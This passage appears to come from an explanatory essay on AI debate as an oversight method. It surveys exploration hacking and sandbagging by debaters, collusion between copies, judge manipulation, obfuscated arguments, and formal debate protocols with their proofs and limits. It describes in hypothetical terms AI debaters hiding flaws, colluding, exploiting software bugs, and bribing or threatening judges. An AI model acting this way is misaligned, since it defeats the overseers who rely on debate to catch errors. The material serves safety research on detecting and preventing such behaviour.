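Two of the six methods estimate how much more reward a debater could find. Developers could train a separate model to predict what the debater would gain by exploring further, or they could have a trusted model attempt each debate many times and keep its best attempt. If the trusted model's best attempt out of a hundred scores much higher than its typical attempt, a debater with plenty of training should have been able to make a similar improvement. This sets only a minimum standard for the debater, because a weak trusted model may never think of the objection that a stronger debater is hiding.

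Developers could instead examine the debater's internal workings. One proposal is to use them to build a formal explanation of its behaviour, then use that explanation to predict whether training stopped because the debaters had reached equilibrium or because they had failed to explore. Another is to study how the model responds to small disturbances, looking for training data that would raise its reward by an unusually large amount. Such data would suggest that the model was close to a much better strategy it had avoided. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that new methods that use a model's internals will be necessary.

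Researchers could also deliberately build models that hack their exploration, and test ways of forcing them to explore. If a technique reliably worked on these models, developers could argue that a debater trained with it was unlikely to be hiding much. The strength of that argument would depend on how closely these models resembled one that had learned to hide things by itself.

The sixth proposal is the most direct test of a pair of debaters. Developers freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her average reward was 0.5 and is still 0.48 after a lot more training, Bob has found little to use against her. If it falls to 0.2, he had about 0.3 to gain, and the pair wasn't at equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues propose this as a test of Alice, and count a small drop in her reward as evidence that she wasn't exploration hacking.

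But if Bob was hiding Alice's flaws before the test, he may keep hiding them during it. Her reward will then stay at 0.5, and the developers will conclude that she has no flaws he could exploit. A more convincing test would replace him with an opponent that had no reason to protect her, such as a different model, or one that developers had already trained to expose flaws of the same kind. Developers would also have to read the debates in which Alice's reward fell, to check whether Bob had found an honest objection or a new way to fool the judge.

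### Whether a guarantee asks too much

One commenter under UK AISI's post argued that the sketch moves much of the alignment problem into exploration hacking. If the AI knew a secret password that developers could check but would never guess, a complete guarantee would have to make it reveal the password. More generally, developers would have to be able to get the AI to reveal anything it knew that they could verify, which the commenter considered almost as hard as aligning it. The commenter also doubted that training would ever clearly plateau. Debaters would probably keep getting better at beating earlier versions of themselves, so developers would need a way to decide what level of performance was sufficient.

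The password example is an extreme case, because the model knows the answer and could never say it by accident. The commenter thought it was very feasible to handle some cases of exploration hacking, up to some level of capability. Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* recommends training debaters and critics intensively to point out flaws that people have planted or already know about. It also suggests training a varied group of models on the best attempt any of them makes, so that a flaw would stay hidden only if every model in the group withheld it.

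People can also insert their own arguments into debates between AI systems. Training then includes an example of the objection that Bob would never have produced. Ideally, he learns to stop withholding objections altogether, but he might learn only to raise them in debates that look prepared by people. Redwood Research expects the outcome to depend partly on how well the model can tell such examples from its own work. Planted flaws are also of limited use in debate because people can plant only flaws they understand, and debate is supposed to help with the ones they would miss.

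In 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues divided the way training removes a behaviour into five stages, which clarifies the problem but doesn't guarantee a solution. For Bob to stop hiding back doors, training has to include programs with back doors, and he has to occasionally mention one or hide it so clumsily that the judge notices. That slip has to change his reward, the training algorithm has to adjust the model in response, and the adjustment has to carry over to other programs. If any stage fails, the behaviour can survive.

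Training can fail at several stages even if the debater isn't scheming. A judge that makes many random errors may not reward Bob's slip. If the judge gives only one verdict after a long debate, training may reinforce the wrong statement. Rewarding the slip may also not change how Bob debates other topics, which Brown and colleagues identified as the main reason deliberate underperformance persisted in their debate experiments. A developer who finds a debater still hiding flaws therefore shouldn't assume that it is resisting training on purpose.

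Brown and colleagues count collusion between debaters as a form of exploration hacking. They think self-play makes collusion easier because copies of a model can coordinate better, but also riskier because a copy that slips and fails to collude can gain reward under zero-sum scoring, and training can then reinforce the slip. They expect the outcome to depend heavily on whether the copies ever slip. They also warn that punishing clumsy attempts at collusion may teach a model to make better ones.

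### Loss and regret

Even the choice of how to score a debater can hide what is lost when the debater stays silent. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies two debaters who have to learn how the judge decides. In each debate, a Proposer argues for an answer it has suggested, and a Responder argues against it. The debaters find out who won but never learn the true answer. The judge is reliable in the sense that the Proposer always has some way to defend a correct answer against every reply, and never has one for a wrong answer.

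The usual way to score the Responder is by its loss, the number of debates it fails to win. Lechner and colleagues show that this score is useless for comparing strategies by their worst case. In the worst case, the Proposer is right every time and always chooses an argument that nobody can refute, so the Responder loses all *T* debates whatever it says. Every strategy is therefore optimal by this measure, including one that never objects.

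Regret counts the debates that the Responder lost but could have won. A debate is irrefutable if the Proposer gives the right answer with an argument that no reply can defeat. If the Responder loses *L*ᴿ debates and *U* debates are irrefutable, its regret is *L*ᴿ − *U*. For example, if it loses 75 of 100 debates and 60 were irrefutable, its regret is 15.

Regret also limits how often the Proposer's answers can be wrong. An irrefutable debate always has a right answer, so the number of wrong answers *M* is at most *T* − *U*. Exactly one debater loses each debate, so *T* = *L*ᴾ + *L*ᴿ, where *L*ᴾ is the number the Proposer loses. Therefore

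*M* ≤ *L*ᴾ + (*L*ᴿ − *U*).

The Proposer could always have won by giving the right answer with the right argument, so its regret is *L*ᴾ. The sum of the two regrets is therefore an upper limit on the number of mistakes. In the example, the limit is 25 + 15 = 40.

Lechner and colleagues illustrate the difference with one yes-or-no question, asked repeatedly. The Proposer chooses an answer and one of two arguments. One argument leads the judge to the truth regardless of the reply, while the other leads the judge to accept whichever answer the Responder supports. The Proposer doesn't know the right answer or which argument is which, so it picks an answer and an argument at random, keeps the pair while it wins, and replaces it when it loses.

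If the Responder always agrees with the Proposer, there is a one-in-four chance that the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the argument that lets the Responder decide. A Proposer that starts this way wins every debate, so it never switches. Averaged over all starts, at least a quarter of the answers are wrong, or 250 in 1,000 debates. If the Responder always disagrees, every combination of answer and argument except the right one loses immediately, and the expected number of wrong answers is at most 1.5, however many debates follow.

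In ordinary debate training, a debater can still lose reward by staying silent. The Responder that always agrees loses debates it could have won, so rewarding it for each win gives it a reason to disagree. The result shows that developers can't use a guarantee about worst-case loss to determine whether it does disagree. They could use regret, but to calculate it they would have to know which debates no reply could have won. An exploration guarantee has much the same problem, because it also depends on the reward a debater could have received by saying something else.

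Regret isn't a complete solution either. In another example from Lechner and colleagues, opposed debaters that minimise their worst-case regret can still be wrong in half of all debates, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. The researchers suggest that training debaters to cooperate may be worth exploring. However, their cooperating debaters share the goal of finding the right answer. Developers worried about collusion can't assume this, because their concern is that debaters will cooperate towards a different goal.

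### Competing to manipulate the judge

Exploration guarantees address debaters that hold back, but two superhuman debaters might hold nothing back and still mislead the judge. Another commenter under UK AISI's post found it hard to believe that such debaters would learn to convey subtle truths instead of ending up in a "manipulation tug-of-war". Each would look for whatever moved the judge most, without needing to help the other. Thorough exploration could make this worse by helping them find the judge's weaknesses. Buhl and colleagues say that more exploration won't necessarily help if the reward is bad.

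The researchers behind the sketch replied that they were also quite unsure, and wanted to see what happened once language models became better at debating. They thought honesty had a better chance in recursive debate, where the debaters narrow the dispute down to one small claim. A debater can then lose because of a single inconsistency or manipulative move, which it can no longer bury among many other claims. The debate training that Kenton and colleagues reported in 2026 is mildly encouraging, because accuracy levelled off, whereas it fell when a judge alone set the reward. However, they tested it on mathematics problems with known answers.

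The sketch also assumes that the system is not extremely superhuman. The commenter expected little time between AI capable enough to help and AI that is radically superhuman. The authors were more optimistic, but agreed that the low-stakes claim was the weakest part of their case, partly because the AI might persuade people to abandon the precautions.

Occasional successes at manipulation could also do disproportionate damage. Lechner and colleagues prove that, for some sets of possible judges, *k* wrong verdicts can cause a number of wrong answers proportional to *k* times *d*, where *d* is the worst-case number of mistakes for the best deterministic debaters with a perfect judge. This holds even when the debaters cooperate to find the truth.

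Recursive debate also works best against manipulation that depends on a claim the judge can reject. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that asking whether a paper contains untrue claims may not catch a paper that is accurate but subtly misleading. They suggest debating each action the agent takes while preparing the paper, which should catch some of these cases. They think other methods may be needed for choices that look harmless separately but do damage together.

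## Models of selective evidence when facts cannot be faked

An AI system can write an accurate but misleading paper by choosing which true results to include. Economists have studied this kind of selection for decades using models called disclosure games. In these games, people who hold evidence decide what to show a decision maker, who can check whatever they show but can't see what they leave out. Nobody can lie, so any harm comes from the selection.

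### When an opponent brings everything out

Suppose Alice is selling a program and has a certified test score between 0 and 10. If the score is 10, she shows it. A seller who shows nothing must have 9 or less, so a seller with a 9 gains by showing it too, and the same reasoning applies down the scale. Economists call this unravelling. It happens when the judge treats silence as bad news. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, conclude that such a judge may not need competing parties, provided the judge also knows which facts matter and what the party wants.

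A naive judge takes the evidence at face value, so a single seller can easily mislead them. Adding a second seller doesn't generally solve the problem, because both may want to hide the same fact. In the hospital example, once Alice and Bob had each recommended a licence, neither could gain by mentioning the missing weekend tests. But Milgrom and Roberts find that if the parties' interests are opposed enough, competition can reduce or remove the judge's need for knowledge and sophistication.

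Suppose the judge is about to give the wrong verdict because some facts are missing. If the debaters want opposite verdicts, one of them prefers the right verdict and can show every relevant fact. Even a naive judge would then decide correctly. A wrong verdict therefore can't be an equilibrium, even if both debaters care only about winning.

This argument requires the losing debater to know all the facts and be able to show them at no cost. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) studies the case where each party has its own evidence, or sometimes none, so a silent party may have nothing to show. If parties can show evidence at no cost, each reveals exactly what it would have revealed without a rival, so the judge benefits from hearing Bob's evidence but learns nothing more from Alice because of his presence.

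If showing evidence has a downside for a debater, adding a rival can make her less forthcoming. Suppose Alice's evidence makes her 60% sure that her answer is right, while the judge will be 50% sure if she says nothing. Showing the evidence would gain her ten percentage points, but suppose the downside is as bad for her as losing ten points, so she is indifferent. Now add Bob, who may have evidence of his own. Alice thinks 60% is closer to the truth, so she expects Bob's evidence to move the judge towards it on average, say from 50% to 53%. Showing her own evidence would then gain her only seven points, so she keeps it to herself. This happens even if Bob wants the opposite verdict, and the judge can end up worse off than with Alice alone.

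The effect reverses if Alice instead loses ten points for hiding evidence. She is then indifferent between hiding and revealing it when her silence would leave the judge at 70%. She expects Bob's evidence to pull that down towards 60%, so she reveals hers. This suggests penalizing AI debaters when an audit finds that they withheld relevant evidence. Developers could keep the total reward fixed by giving the deducted points to the opponent.

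### Showing two facts out of five

In a short debate, the losing debater may know every relevant fact but not have room to present them all. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) study this problem with a small model in *Debates and Decisions*. In one of their examples, Alice says that television channel A is better than channel B, and Bob disagrees. For each of the five weekdays, an expert has written a report naming the better channel that day. The better channel overall is the one that wins on most days.

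Both debaters have read all five reports, but the judge has read none and has time for only two. Neither debater can fake a report, and each can show only reports that favour its own side. There are 32 possible combinations of results, all equally likely. A debate rule is good if the judge reaches the wrong verdict in few of these combinations when both debaters play as well as they can.

| Who shows reports | What the judge requires | Wrong verdicts out of 32 |
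|---|---|---|
| Alice shows two | Any two | 10 |
| Alice shows two | Two from Monday to Wednesday, or Thursday and Friday | 4 |
| Each shows one, simultaneously | The best available rule | 5 |
| Alice shows one, then Bob | Bob replies from the same part of the week, Monday to Wednesday or Thursday to Friday | 7 |
| Alice shows one, then Bob | The best available rule | 3 |

If any two reports from Alice are enough, she wins wrongly in all ten cases where exactly two days favour her. Accepting only two reports from the first three days, or reports from both of the last two, reduces this to four cases. Alice still never loses wrongly, because whenever at least three days favour her, she has one of these pairs.

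The best debate lets Bob see Alice's report before he replies. Under one optimal rule, he wins only with these replies:

- Monday: he must answer with Tuesday.
- Tuesday: he must answer with Wednesday or Friday.
- Wednesday: he must answer with Thursday.
- Thursday: he must answer with Tuesday or Friday.
- Friday: he must answer with Monday or Thursday.

Suppose channel A was better only on Monday and Wednesday. If Alice shows Monday's report, Bob answers with Tuesday's, and if she shows Wednesday's, he answers with Thursday's. He wins either way, as he should. Now suppose channel A was also better on Tuesday. If Alice shows Monday's report, Bob can no longer give the reply he needs, which is Tuesday's report. He can show Thursday's, which is equally true and counts as much, but he loses. The rule gives the wrong result if channel A was better only on Monday and Tuesday, because Alice can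 still win by showing Monday's report.

The judge has a reason to treat Tuesday's report as a better reply than Wednesday's, though this may seem unfair. If Alice shows Monday's report and Bob answers with Wednesday's, the judge can infer that Tuesday's favoured Alice, since otherwise Bob would have shown it. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, Glazer and Rubinstein calculate that Alice is then right in three of the four remaining cases. If Bob answers with Tuesday's report instead, five cases fit the way both debaters play, and Alice is right in only one. A judge who simply counted the reports would miss this difference, because each side shows one report in both debates.

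For the same reason, one of two reports need not be stronger than the other. Alice wins if she opens with Monday and Bob answers with Wednesday, and she also wins if she opens with Wednesday and he answers with Monday. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule contains a pair of reports like this.

People seem to have a similar intuition. When Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students at Tel Aviv University how to answer a report about Tuesday, about 69% chose Wednesday's report over Thursday's. In another question, half of 38 students chose to answer evidence that education was getting worse in Bangkok with evidence from Manila instead of Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. These surveys were small and measured only which replies people chose, so they didn't test whether judges who draw such inferences make fewer mistakes.

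The judge also needs the right rule, and people are unlikely to find the optimal one, which is hard to put into words. The simpler rule in the table, that Bob must answer with a day from the same part of the week, produces seven mistakes, more than listening to Alice alone with a well-chosen requirement. Adding an opponent can therefore make a judge less accurate if it leaves less room for evidence and the judge misinterprets the replies.

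One way to avoid all the mistakes is to let the debaters claim more than they prove. Alice names three days on which channel A was better. She can lie, but Bob wins if he can show a report that contradicts one of her claims. The judge reads at most one report and always reaches the right verdict. This setup is much closer to the original idea of AI debate than a contest in which debaters may only reveal facts. It also suggests that banning unproven claims could be a mistake, because an opponent can refute a false claim but not an omission.

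### Feature debates

Kovařík and Carey study a more general version, which they call a feature debate. They describe the world as a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. A question is a function *f* that turns these features into the right answer, also between 0 and 1. The debaters know every feature. Each gives an answer, then they take turns revealing the true value of one feature at a time, until each has revealed *N*.

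The judge's final estimate, *e*, is the average value of *f* across all the possibilities that the revealed features leave open. If Alice answered *a* and Bob answered *b*, her reward is

|*e* − *b*| − |*e* − *a*|,

and his is the same number with the opposite sign. For example, if the judge ends at 0.7 after Alice said 0.8 and Bob said 0.4, Alice receives 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The judge understands each fact correctly but ignores the fact that an interested party chose it.

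Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if optimal play always leads to the right answer. A feature debate is truth-promoting whenever the question depends on no more than *N* features, because either debater can reveal them all alone. If the question depends on even *N* + 1 features, the error can be as large as 1, and for some questions it averages 0.5.

A single missing fact can reverse the judge's verdict. For example, suppose a stairwell light has three switches and is on if an odd number of them are up. The judge knows that each switch is up 10% of the time, independently of the others. In fact, all three are up, so the light is on.

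| What the judge has seen | Judge's estimate that the light is on |
|---|---|
| No switches | 24% |
| One switch, up | 82% |
| Two switches, both up | 10% |
| Three switches, all up | 100% |

Suppose Alice says the light is on, Bob says it is off, and each may reveal one fact to the judge. If Alice goes first and reveals a switch, Bob reveals another and lowers the judge's estimate that the light is on to 10%. She does better to reveal something irrelevant, such as the colour of the stairs, because Bob then does the same and the estimate stays at 24%. If Bob goes first, Alice can guarantee a final estimate of 82%. The winner depends on who speaks first, even though neither debater says anything false.

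Kovařík and Carey suggest using this as a warning sign. If reversing the order changes the debaters' rewards a lot, the debate probably isn't leading the judge to the truth. But a debate can fail without this sign. Suppose a safe opens only if three dials are all set correctly, and the judge thinks each has a 10% chance of being right. All three are right, but each debater may reveal only two facts. Whoever goes first, Alice can show only two correct dials and Bob can reveal irrelevant facts about the paint, so the judge puts the chance that the safe will open at only 10%.

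If the debaters can choose their answers, both should say 10%, because the judge will end up at 10%. Both know that the safe opens, but neither gains by saying so. Each debater is only maximising its own reward, though the result looks like collusion. Giving each debater a third turn fixes this problem, because Alice can then show the last dial.

A debater can also use up the opponent's turns. Suppose Bob reveals that a bridge's steel supplier once recalled a faulty batch. Alice has to spend a turn showing that the builders used a different batch, and if the explanation takes several turns, she may have none left for the main argument. Kovařík and Carey construct questions with many such distractions, which are true but harmless once explained.

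Even simple lists of pros and cons can mislead if the debate is short. Suppose Alice has ten independent facts, each of which doubles the odds that she is right, and Bob has two, each of which divides them by eight. Starting from even odds, all twelve facts favour Alice by 2¹⁰/8² = 16 to 1. If each debater shows only two facts, the odds are 2²/8², or 16 to 1 against her. If Bob shows both of his facts, Alice needs to show seven of hers to come out ahead.

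In this kind of debate, a judge can at least estimate how much evidence is missing, as long as the debaters show their strongest facts first. Alice's second fact only doubled the odds, so none of her remaining facts can do more. If the judge knows that eight relevant facts remain, those facts together could multiply the odds in her favour by up to 2⁸ = 256. That would be enough to reverse the verdict, so the judge knows the debate was too short to settle the question.

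Short debates work better when most of the answer depends on a few features. Kovařík and Carey consider debates in which each statement halves the uncertainty about one feature. If the first feature can change the answer by at most 1/2, the second by at most 1/4, and so on, they prove that the error is at most about 0.11 after 15 rounds and 0.006 after 55. The safe is difficult for short debates because its last dial matters as much as its first.

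### Reading an opponent's silence

A judge who drew conclusions from Bob's replies would do much better with the safe. If the third dial were wrong, Bob could win immediately by showing it, so his talking about the paint instead is good evidence that the dial is right. The judge can make up for the missing turn by considering why Bob didn't use his own turns better.

But this works only if Bob would have spoken. Let *m* be the chance that he stays silent when the third dial is wrong. After Alice has shown the first two dials and Bob has said nothing useful, the probability that the third is right is

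0.1/(0.1 + 0.9*m*).

| Chance that Bob stays silent about a wrong dial | Probability that the safe opens |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 100% | 10% |

Even if Bob reports nine out of ten wrong dials, the judge is still close to undecided when Bob reports nothing. The calculation is the same whether he misses the other wrong dials or hides them.

Collusion is therefore especially harmful to a sophisticated judge. Suppose the third dial is wrong, Alice shows only the first two, and Bob keeps quiet to help her. A judge who assumes that Bob would have exposed the flaw becomes certain that the safe will open, though it won't. A naive judge, who concludes nothing from Bob's silence, still puts the chance at 10%. Before teaching an AI judge to draw conclusions from silence, developers would need a good estimate of how often debaters raise the flaws they could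 raise. Planting flaws could help them get one.

### What may differ in an AI debate

Two copies of one AI model with the same documents closely resemble the equally informed debaters in Glazer and Rubinstein's model, though both may still miss a fact or face an obfuscated argument. Giving them different documents or tools would make the debate more like Kartik and colleagues' model, in which having a rival doesn't necessarily make a party reveal more.

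Making the facts verifiable is harder. Software can check whether a quotation appears in a text, and it could stop debaters from faking pixels in the 2018 image experiment. Few judges could check a claim that no other study contradicts the quoted one. The judge in a feature debate also knows exactly how each fact bears on the answer, but in the trial ward example, the judge might know that the hospital hired two surgeons and still not know how much they reduced waiting times. Even if the judge saw every fact, the debaters would then still argue about what the facts mean.

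A judge's prejudices are easier to correct in a long debate. A judge who wrongly thinks that dials are usually right will be too confident after seeing two of the three, but will know the answer after seeing them all. But revealing more dials may not help if the judge is wrong about what makes the safe open.

In these models, each debater also has a fixed interest in one side winning. If training leaves a debater caring about something else, that debater may not reveal what the other has hidden, and Milgrom and Roberts's argument no longer applies.

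Finally, real debaters can do things the models leave out. Kovařík and Carey warn that a debater might exploit a bug in the debate software or a corresponding weakness in a human judge. It might also offer the judge a bribe or make a threat. It doesn't need to be able to follow through, as long as the judge believes it can. An opponent could point out the threat is empty, but a frightened judge may not want to take the risk.

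Kovařík and Carey mention two possible ways to detect such problems. Developers could test the judge on the subject before and after the debate, to see whether the arguments improved the judge's understanding. They could also hold a second debate about whether one of the debaters was arguing fairly, although that may be even harder to judge than the original question.

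## What the formal debate protocols prove, and the freedom they leave

In the television example, the judge needed to read only one report when the debaters could make claims they hadn't proved. Researchers have proved similar results for questions far too large for anyone to check in full. The value of these results depends on how much computing the debaters can do and which arguments the rules allow.

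### Counting primes with a judge who checks one number

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers are below one million. The answer is 78,498, but Alice says 78,499. The judge can test whether a number is prime, but has no time to test a million of them. In the debate that Irving and colleagues describe, Alice has to say how many of the primes are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. Her two figures must add up to 78,499, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds, a single number remains. If it is 999,999, Alice is claiming that it is prime, and the judge can see that it is divisible by three.

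The judge has done some addition and tested one number. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate about the primes below a 100-digit number would take about 330 rounds. If Alice gives the right total, she can split every range correctly and Bob has nothing to attack, so her best strategy is to tell the truth at the start.

Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A judge working alone can answer only questions that are quick to solve. With one debater, the judge can also answer questions whose solutions are quick to check. With two, the judge can settle claims of the form "Alice can say something that Bob has no good reply to", and each further statement adds another layer to the claims the judge can settle. If the number of statements can grow moderately with the size of the question, debate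 can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go, with a limit on the number of moves, is an example.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Counting the primes below a 100-digit number would take very roughly 10⁵⁰ steps with the best method that Irving and colleagues cite. Without the true counts, an honest Alice can't answer and Bob can't tell which half is wrong. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

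The method also fails for simulations that involve chance. Suppose Alice simulates 1,000 tosses of a fair coin and reports heads every time. Each toss is plausible by itself, so a judge who checks only one toss finds nothing wrong. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

### Questioning a copy of the debater

Debaters who argue in ordinary language can also change what they mean. Suppose Alice says a bridge can carry heavy lorries. When Bob shows that a 40-tonne lorry would damage it, she says she meant 20-tonne lorries. If he had instead pointed out that the local quarry's lorries weigh 40 tonnes, she would have said she meant those.

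Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem in debates between people and dealt with it by cross-examination. When Alice is an AI, the software saves a copy of her each time she makes a statement. Bob can later ask the copy what she meant, and the copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate. If it says 40 tonnes, Alice can't switch to 20 without contradicting it in front of the judge. She therefore has to settle the details in advance, which gives Bob a fixed argument to attack. Human debaters can't be copied, so one substitute was to have a teammate answer after reading the debate only up to the original statement.

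Barnes and Christiano report that cross-examination also extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. Bob can question copies of Alice about different parts of such a proof and look for contradictions. This result, too, assumes unlimited computing power.

Another of their rules covers claims that are true but misleading together. If Alice says that waiting times fell in the trial ward and that the ward was using the new program, Bob can't win by challenging either claim, because both are true. Barnes and Christiano therefore add a question to every round: given these claims, which answer is better? If Bob knows about the two new surgeons, he can then dispute the implication that the program shortened waiting times.

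### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

These rules don't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. Suppose Alice claims that a 617-digit number is prime, but it is the product of two primes of about 309 digits each. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know she is wrong. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them.

Alice divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, but Bob doesn't know which, so he has about a 10% chance of picking it. Alice then divides the range he picked into ten. After six rounds, there is about a one-in-a-million chance that his range still contains the factor, and they would need about 300 more rounds to reach a single number, so he will almost certainly end up attacking a true claim.

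Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would defeat debate. Bob might persuade the judge that finding factors is much harder than running the test, so his failure to find one means little. They worry more about a general recipe. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim, *F*. She picks a statement *A* that has an even chance of being true and that neither debater can settle. She then makes two claims:

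- *A* is true.
- If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

In logic, an "if" claim is false only when its condition is true and its conclusion is false. So Alice's "if" claim is false if *A* is true, and her other claim is false if *A* is false. Exactly one of the two is false, but Bob can't tell which. Alice can support each claim with two more by a similar trick, using new statements that nobody can settle. Every step doubles the number of claims, but still exactly one is false. After ten steps, Bob faces 1,024 claims, each with a 1-in-1,024 chance of being the false one.

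Barnes and Christiano found that they could build arguments like this for all the physics questions they studied. A judge can't reject an argument for being long, because honest ones can be just as long. In two honest arguments they mapped out, less than half of the reasoning already took about 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single small claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

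As in the dam example, it isn't enough for Bob to insist that there must be a flaw somewhere, since he could say the same about a sound argument.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that the judge can essentially trust only what debaters with limited computing power could verify themselves. In complexity theory, this reduces what debate can settle from PSPACE to MA, the class of problems with short proofs that a judge can check using random choices. Much expert knowledge may lie outside these limits. For example, an experienced physicist may be right to be 90% confident in an answer without being able to write a reasonably short argument that a layperson could check.

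### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoid the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument. Suppose she has written a computer program. In a recursive debate, Bob might say that a function returns the wrong value. The debaters would narrow this down until they disagreed only about which version of a library the program uses, which the judge can look up. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice has to document how every part works, in steps a person could check. Bob can then go through the steps to find a faulty one, and the judge checks only that step.

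The name refers to two kinds of efficiency. The honest debater needs little more computing power than solving the problem alone would take, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. If Alice writes a legal contract, for example, people read the same small number of sentences whether the contract has ten pages or a thousand.

The disadvantage is that Alice can't leave anything out. To count the primes below a million by testing each number, she would have to write out a million tests instead of answering questions for 20 rounds. The protocol therefore works for problems the debaters can solve in full, but it can't settle much larger ones by examining a few branches.

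Another version of the protocol handles uncertain judgements and solves the coin-toss problem. Alice writes the argument as a long string of zeros and ones, and before each digit she states the probability that it will be a one. To set the digit, each debater gets a random number between 0 and 1 from a copy of the other. The protocol adds the two numbers and drops anything before the decimal point. The digit is a one if the result is no higher than Alice's probability. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3, so if she said 0.4, the digit is a one. As long as one debater's number is truly random, the other can't arrange for 1,000 heads in a row.

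Bob can object to any of Alice's probabilities. The judge then samples the disputed step many times, and Alice loses if her figure is too far from the average. The number of samples doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but it can be very large. Let *K* measure how much small errors in the steps can change the final answer. Even if *K* is 1, the formula that Holland and colleagues give for this protocol requires about 20 million samples of one step. If the step is a human judgement, a person has to make a new judgement for every sample. The formula is designed to make the proof work, so a practical version might need far fewer samples.

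### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to recursive debate but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this process on the chosen claim until they reach one the judge can check.

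Suppose Bob thinks there is a 60% chance that Alice's program works, and Alice says this is too low. She splits the claim into smaller claims about tests of the program, and the probabilities Bob gives them imply a 90% chance that it works. Alice earns the difference, 0.3, multiplied by a weight for that round, and Bob loses the same amount. If she had said 60% was too high, she would have lost that amount instead. In the last round, the judge's answer replaces Bob's new estimate. The weights increase towards the end, so if an honest Alice loses points while Bob is lying, she can win back more than that when the judge answers.

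Now suppose Alice makes ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and nobody knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. He can still say her overall argument is certainly wrong, because he is allowed to say that exactly one of the ten claims is false. Alice will probably pick a true claim, and Bob's probability for it will be off by only 0.1. If she does the same in the next round, he will be off by about 0.01. She gains very little because she doesn't know which claim is false either.

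Bob could attack a sound argument in the same way. If an argument has 1,000 steps and all of them must be right, he can give each a 0.1% chance of being wrong and still say that one of them certainly is. The protocol can't distinguish this argument from an obfuscated one, so it rejects both. This stops obfuscated arguments from succeeding, but it also loses some true conclusions.

The arguments it can accept are stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each part has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a *ρε* chance. Suppose 400 of 600 studies show that a drug works. About 100 of the 400, or a quarter, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so *ρ* is about 4. For the argument with 1,000 necessary steps, *ρ* is 1,000. The original proof contained an error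 because it defined stability using conditional probabilities, and a 2026 revision corrected it.

If Alice can answer every smaller claim and has a stable argument, she can secure an average reward of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels in the argument. If she often gives wrong answers, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward below this amount. Developers could therefore use her average reward to tell whether training had succeeded.

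In practice, the difference might be hard to measure. If *ρ* is 4 and there are three levels, the threshold is 1/256, or about 0.004. The proof guarantees that Alice is right more than 95% of the time only if her reward exceeds its limit by no more than 1/25,600. The bound on Bob's computing power grows with the inverse square of that number, and even faster with the number of parts in each split. Going from two parts to ten multiplies the bound by about 84 million. The theorem's conclusion that Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice therefore holds only if each claim splits into a few parts.

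### Choosing what to check at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose Alice says that a statistical assumption is justified because 66 of 99 published papers support it. Bob picks one of the 66 at random. If most papers don't support the assumption, at most 49 do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob's chance of picking one of those is therefore at least 17/66, or about 26%.

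If Alice had claimed only 50 supporting papers, one error would have been enough to change the conclusion, and Bob might have had only a 2% chance of finding it. The protocol lets him object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses. For more complicated arguments, Bob solves an optimisation problem to work out how often to pick each part. If the argument passes the sensitivity test, he has at least a 1/*ρ* chance of picking a false part, where *ρ* is the stability measure from before.

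The debate then continues with the part he picked, so over *d* levels he has at least a 1/*ρ*ᵈ chance of catching a false answer. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, this is only 1 in 64, but repeating the debate 300 times raises it to 99%. If each claim splits into 99 parts, the protocols compare as follows.

| Method | Claims Alice has to write | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Check the whole argument | 980,199 | 970,299 |
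| Doubly-efficient debate | 980,199 | 1 |
| Random selection, repeated 300 times | At most 89,100 | 300 |

For prover-estimator debate, the bound on Bob's computing power would include a factor of 2²⁹⁷, a number with 90 digits.

The new protocol also gives a stronger guarantee, that honesty is the best strategy for each debater on every question, whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, honesty wins only on average over many questions, and Bob's best strategy depends on what Alice does. Li and colleagues expect the stronger guarantee to make training easier. They also prove that no protocol can do much better on these problems if asking questions is its only source of information about human judgement. Even if Bob and the judge could see the whole argument, they would need to ask a number of questions proportional to *ρ*ᵈ, because otherwise the errors could be in the places they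 were least likely to check.

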